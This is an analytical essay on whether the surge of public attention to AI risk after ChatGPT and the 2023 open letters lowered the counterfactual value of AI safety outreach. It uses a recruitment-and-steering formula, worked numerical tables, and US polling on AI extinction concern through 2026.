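# Whether mainstream attention to AI risk after 2023 reduced the counterfactual value of outreach

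## What is the argument, and what changed in 2023?

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that do technical research, policy work or support work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It is small, and part of it recruits new people through student groups, courses, workshops and career advice. Recruiters justify the expense by saying that most of the people they bring in would otherwise have done something else. That became less certain from late 2022, as a hugely popular chatbot, two open letters and an international summit made the dangers of AI a regular news topic. People who once needed a student group to tell them about the subject could now read about it in the news. People in the field have since disagreed about whether recruitment still achieves as much as it did.

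According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours attributes some of that growth to public interest in AI and much of it to active recruiting and training. But 80,000 Hours is itself a recruiter, and the dispute is over how to divide the credit between these causes.

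A computer science student who joined an AI safety reading group in 2019 would have been new to the subject unless they moved in a few particular circles. *AI Safety University Groups*, a guide for student organisers from before ChatGPT, mentions that some students already knew something from effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), Robert Miles's YouTube channel, or the web forum LessWrong. Everyone else learned from the group that advanced AI might be dangerous and that some people worked on the problem for a living. The group also gave them a reading list, some friends and perhaps an introduction to a researcher.

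If the same student arrives in 2024, they have already read in the news that famous AI scientists compare the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, so the group no longer has to introduce the idea. It still provides the reading list, the friends and the introductions. Without the group, the student in 2019 would most likely have worked on something else. In 2024, they might find a course online and apply, or they might worry for a while but still take a job in web development.

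Real careers are more complicated than this. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, tells the story of Adam, who had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group, where he made most of his close friends and met a researcher at a retreat. He went on to a research training programme and then a job. Adam knew about the idea before he joined the group, and his growing sense of urgency came partly from watching language models improve. The group mostly helped by introducing him to people. Asya works for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of such groups, and chose the stories from among people doing work Asya admires, so they are little evidence of how often a reading group has this effect. But they do suggest that these groups have always done more than tell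 students about the risk.

### Recruiting, steering and campaigning

Outreach is deliberate effort to bring people into the AI safety field. Field-building is the wider term, which also covers training people and founding organisations; some funders, including Coefficient Giving, call it capacity-building. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". An effort can grow the field without shaping it, or the reverse. Steering means shaping the field by changing what newcomers know, work on or join, including newcomers who would have come anyway.

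The usual case for outreach is a multiplier argument. In Asya's simple version, you can spend some time on direct work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend would nearly double your lifetime contribution. Asya adds that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people like you. The argument also assumes that the friend wasn't already going to take up the work.

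That condition is what people mean by the counterfactual value of outreach, which is the difference between what happens with the outreach and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, an organisation with seven staff that has reached more than 7,000 people through its courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field, but BlueDot can't take credit for all of those careers because many of these people would have joined the field anyway. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which comes to nearly 100 careers. That estimate depends on the 10%, which is assumed rather than measured. If news coverage had reduced the true figure to 2%, the courses would account for only about 20 careers, even though BlueDot's enrolment numbers would be the same.

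Campaigning for public support differs from outreach that recruits people into the field, though the same organisations sometimes do both. A campaigner wants votes, signatures and pressure on legislators, so a nurse who writes to a member of parliament about AI is a success for the campaign even though she has not joined the field. In spring 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a dispute about campaigning. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that whichever organised constituencies show up will shape the laws on AI. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a popular movement would end up dropping the extinction risks it was created to address, and would squander the field's credibility as a body of experts. Whichever of them is right, the answer would not settle whether a reading group at a technical university changes anyone's career.

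Some people start working on AI risk after reading about it in the mainstream press. John Sherman, a television and video producer who says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier, came across a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger to the public. He got involved without being recruited by a course or student group, and cases like his make recruiters wonder how much they add.

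### From ChatGPT to the summits

*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) dates ChatGPT's launch to 30 November 2022. In a modest announcement, OpenAI (2022) offered a free "research preview", asked users for feedback, and acknowledged that ChatGPT could be wordy and give plausible but wrong answers. The announcement did not mention extinction. ChatGPT made AI familiar to a vast number of people, and others then connected what those people were seeing with a catastrophe.

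The first of the two letters was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It listed propaganda and lost jobs as concerns alongside the possible "loss of control of our civilization". It has 31,810 signatures.

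On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists had signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the aim was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. A student who raised the subject with a supervisor in 2019 risked looking like a crank, but after May 2023 the student could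 reply that several people who wrote the supervisor's own textbooks had signed the statement.

Governments followed in the autumn. The first AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Further summits were held in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025), then in New Delhi in February 2026. There, the Swiss president confirmed Geneva as the next host, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host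 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Geneva summit is planned for 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Safety is no longer in the summit's title, though it remains among the aims. The continuing summits do not by themselves show that public attention to the risks lasted.

The field itself generated some of the attention that may have made later outreach less necessary. The Center for AI Safety, whose staff gathered the signatures, lists field-building and advocacy in its mission. That publicity may have been very worthwhile, but how much the next reading group or course adds now is a separate question.

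### Two opposed claims

The sceptical claim is that people would now enter the field without outreach. The main obstacle used to be that they hadn't heard of AI risk, and the news removed it for almost everyone without further work by the field. It probably reached the likeliest recruits first, since technically able students who follow AI closely hear about such things early and know how to find a course or a job listing. A group that keeps recruiting will still meet many keen people, some of whom will enter the field. It will be tempted to take credit for all of those who do, though most would have entered anyway.

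In mid-2023 an organiser who had helped set up MIT's AI safety student group conceded in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (EA CB is effective altruism community building) that the surge in attention might have made proactive outreach much less useful than it had been half a year earlier. A commenter agreed that such work seemed "less counterfactual now". Neither took this as a reason to stop. The organiser still wanted more money to go to AI safety groups, partly because MIT's AI safety programmes had drawn about five times as many applications as its effective altruism programmes for a similar amount of publicity. That ratio compares two labels in one year, so it cannot show whether the applicants would have turned up without the publicity. The commenter added that outreach had always risked stirring up excitement about powerful AI and so sending people into capabilities work, which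 makes AI systems stronger rather than safer. Because newspapers were now spreading that excitement on a far larger scale, the commenter thought outreach also added less to this risk than before.

The opposing argument is that an influx of newcomers makes guidance more valuable, because their early choices are the hardest to reverse. An academic who starts a laboratory around one research question will hire students and win grants for that question, so a word of advice before the first grant application can change the laboratory's direction when years of later argument could not. People who have spent a decade on the subject can tell newcomers which questions look important and which have already led nowhere. When a thousand people arrive in a year instead of ten, there are more chances to give such advice, and it is just as valuable to those who would have entered the field without outreach.

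Interested newcomers also don't reliably end up doing something useful. Commenters under the MIT organiser's post knew of people who had come in through AI safety programmes, could not or would not find safety jobs, and went to work on capabilities. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia whose organisers hoped to get between one and three students excited. More than 50 people took part in its programmes in the first year, and events averaged over 30 people, but the organisers could not tell how much this had changed anyone's career. They guessed that the effect was "significant but not huge".

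These claims could both be true. A student group might bring in fewer people who would otherwise have stayed away, but do more for each person who comes. The disagreement is then about which effect is larger, and that depends on quantities neither side had measured in 2023. The steering claim also justifies a narrower range of activities than its supporters sometimes imply. If most newcomers would have come anyway, that is a reason to offer mentors and good advice, but little reason to recruit with posters and free pizza.

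### Who saw it coming

About seven months after ChatGPT's release, a long-time LessWrong reader posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) on the site, asking why nobody had spent the previous ten or fifteen years preparing to persuade the wider world. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The question was mainly about campaigning and explicitly excluded technical research and outreach to experts in related fields, though the replies covered a wider range of topics.

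Some commenters rejected the premise. One thought public communication had gone well and credited 20 years of groundwork. Another had met around a hundred people in AI policy while working in Washington for a year and a half. Most of them had been in the field since before 2022, and few read the forum regularly. Others said the premise relied on hindsight, because the economy and health care had mattered vastly more to the average person for 15 years, with no sign that this would suddenly change.

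The most telling answer came from a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In about 2019, the commenter had proposed that someone mend relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers before the subject went mainstream and the two camps fell out in public, but nobody had the time. The commenter wrote that the institute had dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation, and that such a topic got about a fifth of one junior person's working hours. This counts against the steering claim, because a community with nobody to spare for that work in 2019 was unlikely to have many experienced people free to guide newcomers in 2023.

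Yet a few people had expected the surge of interest and acted on it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, posting as "Dan H", wrote that by 2022 a "huge flood of interest" had seemed to be on its way, because he expected language models to pass a threshold on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at which Google would begin to see AI as a threat to its search engine. He had also found well-connected people growing anxious about AI at a party before ChatGPT's release. So he cut back his technical work substantially and turned to outreach and what he called "orienting documents": a competition for short arguments about AI risk, a paper explaining the risks to machine learning researchers, and a textbook for people who could not move to Berkeley to learn the subject in person. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

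Another commenter, a researcher at an industry lab, had expected for at least a couple of years that alignment would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. The researcher saw no good way to improve the public debate and chose to advise individuals instead, especially those with important decisions to make. The change still came faster than the researcher expected. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted the community to have larger requests ready.

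Hendrycks and the researcher both expected a surge of interest, and neither concluded that it would leave them with nothing to do. Hendrycks wrote for people who would soon be looking for something to read, and the researcher went where advice might matter. Both choices were closer to guiding interest than to recruiting people. They described their foresight afterwards, so their accounts call for some caution, but the competition and the paper for machine learning researchers do date from 2022.

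## When does wider attention lower the value of outreach, and when does it raise it?

A short formula can express both the sceptical claim and the steering claim, and it shows what would have to be true for the news of 2023 to have made outreach less valuable.

### What it is worth to reach one person

Suppose a group reaches a student, perhaps at a freshers' fair or on an eight-week course. The student then enters the AI safety field with probability p1, the reached entry rate, and their work there is worth v1. Had the group never reached them, they would have entered with probability p0, the baseline entry rate, and their work would have been worth v0. The value of reaching the student is the expected value with the contact minus the expected value without it:

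p1·v1 − p0·v0

Adding and subtracting p0·v1 splits this into two parts:

(p1 − p0)·v1 + p0·(v1 − v0)

The value of outreach to a student has two parts. The first is recruitment, the extra chance that the student enters the field multiplied by the value of a guided entrant. The second is steering, the chance that the student would have entered anyway (p0) multiplied by the improvement from guidance. When p0 rises, the recruitment part shrinks and the steering part grows, which is why both sides of the dispute can cite the same influx of newcomers as evidence.

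*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), which describes models built for the Center for AI Safety, uses a similar formula. It subtracts the research expected without a programme from the research expected with it, then divides by the cost. It measures research in years of work by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of a 58-year career as a research scientist. The programme's only effect is that those who become research scientists work on adversarial robustness instead of a topic with no relevance to safety, so each student yields an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 extra research years, and the ten together yield 11.6.

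You could call that pure steering, since the same number of students become scientists either way, or pure recruitment, since a scientist working on an irrelevant topic is not in the AI safety field. The total is 11.6 in both cases, because where one draws the boundary of the field only changes how the value divides between steering and recruitment.

A funder's opinions about v1 and v0 could easily matter far more than any effect of news coverage on p0. The modellers noted that two plausible views of which research topics are relevant could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. They also admitted that most of their inputs were guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

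BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows 342 people whom BlueDot accepted onto a course. Only 18 worked on AI safety when they were accepted. After a follow-up survey in January 2024 and a search of their online profiles, BlueDot counted 123 who did so more or less full time, a rise of 105. In their applications, 85 of those 105 had written that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

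If all 20 were extra entrants and all 85 would have come anyway, the counterfactual share was 19%. Both assumptions could be wrong. The 20 stated their plans in January 2022, so the release of ChatGPT ten months later might have drawn some of them in anyway, and some of the 85 might never have found a job without help. If the split is right and an unguided entrant does 60% as much good as a guided one, recruitment contributed the value of 20 guided careers and steering contributed the value of 85 × 0.4 = 34. The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all, which is £7,500 for each extra entrant even if the steering was worth nothing.

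BlueDot also reports that the course helped people find roles sooner. Earlier entry adds another term to the formula, equal to the value of the extra years of work. Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *How valuable is movement growth?* that if a movement will eventually reach the same size anyway, efforts to grow it can only make people join sooner.

### The condition on p1 and p0

Now let public attention raise p0 by Δp0 and p1 by Δp1, while v1 and v0 stay the same. The value of reaching a person changes by v1·Δp1 − v0·Δp0. Attention therefore raises the value of outreach only if

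Δp1 / Δp0 > v0 / v1

The right-hand side is how much good an unguided newcomer does relative to a guided one. If guidance adds nothing, this ratio is 1, and p1 has to rise by more percentage points than p0. If unguided newcomers do 60% as much good, p1 has to rise by more than 0.6 percentage points for each point p0 rises.

If p1 does not rise at all, outreach loses value whenever v0 is above zero. Before the news, the group might have turned a future web developer into a good safety researcher. After the news, the same person would have become a mediocre safety researcher without help, so turning them into a good one is a smaller improvement. Steering reduces this loss but cannot reverse it unless unguided newcomers do net harm, which would put v0 below zero.

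Attention plausibly also lowers v0, because people who come in from a newspaper article know less than those who spent years reading about the subject. But as long as the earlier kind of newcomer still turns up and does as much good as before, the group's work becomes more valuable than it was only if the additional newcomers do harm on average.

The numbers below are made up to illustrate the condition. They show the value of reaching 1,000 people, with v1 = 1 and v0 = 0.6 unless a row lists other values.

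| Case | p0 | p1 | Counterfactual share | Recruitment | Steering | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attention | 0.4% | 2% | 80% | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| Only p0 rises | 1.2% | 2% | 40% | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| p0 and p1 both rise | 1.2% | 3% | 60% | 18 | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| Both rise, but crowding halves v1 and v0 | 1.2% | 3% | 60% | 9 | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Before, with v0 = −0.2 | 0.4% | 2% | 80% | 16 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
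| Only p0 rises, with v0 = −0.2 | 1.2% | 2% | 40% | 8 | 14.4 | 22.4 |

In the second row, the group loses more than a quarter of its value even though steering triples. In the third row, p1 rises by 1 percentage point and p0 by 0.8, a ratio of 1.25, which is well above the threshold of 0.6. The group would break even at a p1 of 2.48%. So in this example, a group needs to become about 25% better at turning contacts into entrants to make up for a tripling of the number who would have entered without it.

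### Why p1 might rise too

News coverage may not make a group's own efforts more successful. Cotton-Barratt, writing mainly about effective altruism, described people by their awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it. Coverage that only spreads awareness raises p0, because students can learn of the idea without the group. It may barely raise p1, because the students the group reached would have heard the idea from the group anyway.

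Attention that makes people more inclined to take part has a different effect. A student whose supervisor no longer thinks the subject is cranky is more likely to act on a newspaper article, and also more likely to accept a group's invitation and stay. When very few people join, a small change in inclination can have a large effect on how many do. Cotton-Barratt imagined a population of about a billion in which inclination follows a bell curve and only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average take part. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000 people to the 72,000 who already qualified.

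Applying the same shift of a tenth of a standard deviation to the 1,000 students above raises p0 from 0.4% to about 0.54% and p1 from 2% to about 2.5%. Because p1 rises about four times as much as p0 in percentage points, the value of reaching the students increases from 17.6 to about 22. The calculation uses a bell curve for convenience and assumes that the news affects reached and unreached students equally. Still, it suggests that coverage raises the value of outreach when it makes people take the risk more seriously and lowers it when it only informs them. The events of 2023 presumably did some of both, and application numbers and headcounts are needed to estimate how far p0 rose.

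### Crowding and harm

The condition treats v1 and v0 as fixed, so a group's outreach can lose value even when the condition is met. In the crowding row, v0/v1 stays at 0.6 and p1 rises by more than the condition requires, but each entrant is worth half as much because jobs or mentors have not kept up with applicants. The total falls to 11.4. A drop of more than about 23% in the value of each entrant would be enough to cancel the gain from the higher p1. In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt listed this effect as an important omission from the original article, since larger movements spend more on coordination and get diminishing returns from extra work. Doubling a movement's size might therefore produce much less than double the value. Whether the AI safety field has reached that stage depends on its openings and its supply of mentors.

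In the last two rows, steering is enough to raise the group's value from 20.8 to 22.4, although p1 has not moved and the counterfactual share has halved. These rows assume that unguided newcomers do harm on average, perhaps by going into capabilities work. That is a demanding assumption, because −0.2 has to be the average for everyone who comes in unguided. If half of them do 0.6 of good, the other half must each do as much harm as a guided researcher does good. The group must also bring all of them up to v1. Establishing that v0 is negative would take evidence about newcomers in general, not just a few known cases of people drifting into capabilities work.

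Asya acknowledges that outreach can also alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, which makes p1 lower than p0 for them. It may also misrepresent the ideas to a broad audience, or give influence to people who make the field worse, which lowers v1 and could make it negative. Asya thinks the benefits have probably far outweighed these harms, but this is an overall judgement with no calculation behind it. Wider attention could change the balance, because where most students already know the basic idea, a clumsy introductory talk can win over fewer people but still put off just as many.

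Averages can also hide which people are entering the field. Modellers for the Center for AI Safety counted one professor as equal to ten research scientists or a hundred engineers. If the news drew in future professors without outreach, while groups still had to recruit the engineers, p0 would hardly change but outreach would lose most of its value. The reverse could happen if the people with the most to offer also had the best alternatives and still needed persuading in person. An organiser who knows only how many people entered cannot tell which of these happened.

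### A falling share is not the same as falling value

Between the first and third rows of the table, the number of extra entrants rises from 16 to 18, even though the counterfactual share falls from 80% to 60%. The number of extra entrants is the number of reached entrants multiplied by the counterfactual share, so it goes from 20 × 0.8 to 30 × 0.6. An organiser who asked each new researcher "would you have come anyway?" would hear "yes" twice as often as before and might wrongly conclude that the group was becoming pointless. At the break-even p1 of 2.48%, the share would have dropped to about 52% with no loss of value.

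The share depends on the ratio of p0 to p1, while recruitment depends on the difference between them, and people easily mistake a trend in one for a trend in the other. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, tested this with 40 students at McGill University. The students saw a graph of death rates for two populations before and after a health programme, and judged whether the inequality between the populations had grown. Half of them then saw a second graph showing the difference between the rates, and the other half saw one showing the ratio. In scenarios where the difference had shrunk but the ratio had grown, both halves at first judged that inequality had increased about a third of the time. After the second graph was added, this rose to 70% among students who saw the ratio and fell to 25% among those who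 saw the difference, though both halves could still see the same death rates.

That experiment was small and on a different subject, but the ratio swayed the students even though they had the raw rates on the screen, whereas an organiser usually has no estimate of p0. The two measures can conflict without either being wrong, which is why *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal, newborn and child health, calls absolute and relative measures of inequality complementary. The forum commenter who wrote in 2023 that outreach seemed "less counterfactual now" may well have been right about the share, but that alone would not show that a group's work had become less valuable.

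It is just as easy to overstate the value of outreach by counting entrants. Entrants rise by 50% between the first and third rows, from 20 to 30, but value rises by only 30%. In the second row, value has fallen by 27% but the group still produces 20 entrants, so it could not detect the loss from its own records.

### The cost of reaching people

A funder cares about value per pound, so the cost of each contact matters as much as its value. In the second row, the group breaks even if each contact costs about 27% less than before. That might happen if students come looking for the group, because it would need fewer posters and stalls.

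Spreading overheads over more students would not be enough. The models for the Center for AI Safety included a high-cost group at a top university with a budget of $350,000. Of this, $68,000 was fixed and the rest grew with the number of students, so doubling that number would cut the cost per student by only about 10%. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper recruitment, and a group that spends most of its money on food, teaching or stipends has little recruitment spending to cut.

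Some groups have had no trouble finding people, but making contacts easily does not necessarily raise p1, as the University of British Columbia's organisers found in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association has about 400 students on its mailing list and took 25 into its safety fellowship after receiving far more applications, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. Because the places are already full, one more applicant adds very little to such a fellowship, however easily news coverage brings them in, unless they are better than the person they displace. An extra teacher would add more by opening new places.

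People who seek out a group are also more likely than people an organiser stops in a corridor to enter the field after joining, and more likely to have entered without it. BlueDot's applicants had sought it out, and about a third of those not already in the field later entered it, compared with 2% in the example. If a group switches from stalls to applications, its p1 will rise sharply even if it is no better at persuading people, so a comparison of its entry rates before and after 2023 has to cover the same kind of student.

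### Groups that reach the same people

Other groups can raise p0 just as the news does. *Why EA Community building* is a forum post for people who wondered whether to run effective altruism groups now that AI safety had become so prominent. It points out that an effective altruism group has less counterfactual impact when it attracts someone whom an AI safety group in the same area was already trying to reach.

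Outreach loses more value when another outreach group raises p0 than when the news raises it by the same amount. Suppose that, before the news, an effective altruism group reaches half of the 1,000 students, and that meeting either group has the same effect as meeting both. For the AI safety group, p0 is now 2% among the students the other group reaches and 0.4% among the rest. The average is 1.2%, the same as in the second row of the table. The AI safety group adds nothing for the half that the other group reaches, because the people brought in that way have already had the guidance, and its value falls to 8.8. When the news was responsible, the value was 12.8, because people whom the news brings in arrive unguided and are worth 0.6, so the group can still improve their work.

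An overlap of half may be too high. One of the forum post's arguments for effective altruism groups is that the question of how to do the most good attracts talented people whom AI safety would not, and that AI safety attracts people whom effective altruism would put off. If the two groups shared only a tenth of their audience, the value would be 15.8, close to the original 17.6. The post therefore suggests that effective altruism groups consider nearby AI safety groups when deciding whom to approach. It adds that the most pressing problems also need people who are not machine learning experts.

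If the groups shared their whole audience, each would have a counterfactual value of zero, because closing either one alone would change nothing. A funder who assessed them separately might then close both and lose the full 17.6. A low figure for one group can mean that the other is doing the same job well, so the funder has to look at the two together before cutting either.

When organisations depend on each other, the error is instead to overstate their combined impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers a project that fails if any one of four organisations drops out. Each organisation's counterfactual impact equals the project's whole benefit, and so does the impact of all four together. If Adam, the Harvard student in Asya's account, needed both his reading group and his research training programme to become a researcher, the organisers of each can truthfully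 claim credit for his entire career, and a funder who adds up their reports will count him twice.

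## How widely is AI risk known now, and does knowing lead anyone to the field?

The sceptical claim assumes that the news has already told nearly everyone about AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, found that only 5% had heard nothing about AI and 76% had heard at least a moderate amount, rising to 89% among those aged 18 to 29. But they may have heard about homework, data centres or lost jobs, and the figures do not show how many know that some scientists think AI could kill everyone.

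### General worry and fear of extinction

Most Americans are uneasy about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace was about right. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% chose "too fast" and 27% "about right" in an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. They also interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone with that worry can think AI is moving too fast without having thought about extinction.

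Polls about extinction have a different weakness, which is that the question itself raises the subject, so people who had never heard of the danger can still express concern about it. Pew came closer to measuring what people already had in mind when it asked those who saw a high risk to society to explain why in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers with 80,000 Hours. Of the 57% of adults who rated the risk high, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, and 17% mentioned losing control of AI. That 17% is about one in ten of all adults. The share who know about the danger must be higher, since people can know about it and worry more about something else, but the answers give little support to the idea that the news has put it in everyone's mind.

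When pollsters do name the danger, the results depend heavily on the wording. In May and June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

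The Quinnipiac figure may be higher partly because alarming news had just broken, but respondents can also say they are "concerned" without holding a strong view. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion, pointed out that "how concerned are you" doesn't make clear whether respondents should consider how likely extinction is.

Even people who think extinction from AI is likely rarely treat AI as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

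### Attention since 2023

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since repeated the question with smaller samples. The table shows the first result, later ones from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), and a late-2024 YouGov result reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing website.

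| Date of poll | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of up to about four points, so the fall to 36% and the recovery are both too large to be due to chance. Three years after the first poll, concern was almost exactly at its original level. The series can't show how much the first wave of news changed people's concern, because it began four months after ChatGPT's release and 12 days after the pause letter.

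The low point fits a complaint by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety. In *Effective AI Outreach*, an undated post that cites articles from January 2025, Wilson wrote that existential risk had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations". Wilson's examples were that journalists had treated the fight over OpenAI's board as a corporate drama, and that neither the Chinese company DeepSeek's new models nor Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, had prompted much coverage of safety. Wilson gave no count of articles and was arguing for more outreach. Still, public concern fell by about as much as one would expect if people had stopped being reminded of the risk.

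Search data suggest that the public was never very curious about AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But these figures may miss some interest, because "AI extinction" is an odd search term and a worried student might look for a course or ask a chatbot instead.

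Wilson's complaint is now out of date. YouGov's figure was still 37% in March 2025 but reached 43% by June. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about AI escaping human control, drew media attention that spring, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September. The timing alone isn't enough to show that the forecast caused the rise.

A larger wave of attention came in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations including the BBC and CBS covered it. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that even leaders of AI companies were calling for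 a slowdown and that President Trump was resisting one.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals are now concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

If attention rises and falls like this, p0 may too. A student who started university in autumn 2024 arrived near the low point, while one who started in autumn 2026 arrived in the middle of a wave. An organiser who assumes both have heard the same news will probably be wrong.

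### From a headline to a job

Someone who enters the field unaided has to hear of the risk, take it seriously, learn that people work on it, believe that they could do such work, and find a way in. The baseline entry rate, p0, is the chance of completing all five steps, so removing one obstacle has a limited effect. If half of a university's computer science students had already heard of AI risk in 2022, telling the other half could at most double p0. The increase would probably be smaller, because the students who had already heard would include most of the keenest. For p0 to triple, as in the earlier example, the news would also have to make a later step more likely.

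Mainstream attention to AI risk after 2023 may have reduced the counterfactual value of outreach. Yam was struck by how many people in Pew's survey brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People knew the idea of a machine turning on its makers decades before ChatGPT, but as fiction. A statement signed by famous scientists gives people a reason to take it seriously.

It is doubtful that this works well. Wilson found that telling friends and family about experts' fears persuaded some and had less effect on others. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. But they were looking for ways to mobilise the public, and a message that doesn't move most people can still recruit a few researchers. They also remark that people already in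 the AI safety community seem unusually able to act on warnings of mortal danger.

Only those few unusual people matter for p0, and national polls can hardly detect them. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If the news led one in 100,000 of them to change careers, 2,600 people would enter a field that had a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, but a poll of a thousand people would not detect the change.

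Polls are mixed on whether people closer to the field are more concerned about human extinction. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. But when YouGov asked about technology in general ending the human race, people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned than the public (43% compared with 41%).

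### What three minutes of reading did

Wilson's pilot study tested whether a short text could make people take the risk more seriously. Each of 100 Americans read one of four texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI can pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about a child who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. The exercise took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 52% said the text had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and another 27% said slightly more. The story did best, at 68% moderately or much more concerned, but differences this large between the texts could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.179).

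The study has serious weaknesses. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 were paid users of the survey site Prolific. Wilson had no comparison group that read about something else. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", so people who picked answers at random would have reported being moderately or much more concerned 40% of the time. Participants also judged their own change of mind immediately after reading, when they could easily guess what Wilson hoped to hear.

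Wilson also describes the effect on concern as moderate, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. That statistic measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts, so it cannot show how much any of the texts changed readers' minds. Wilson did not check whether anyone was still concerned a month later or had taken any action.

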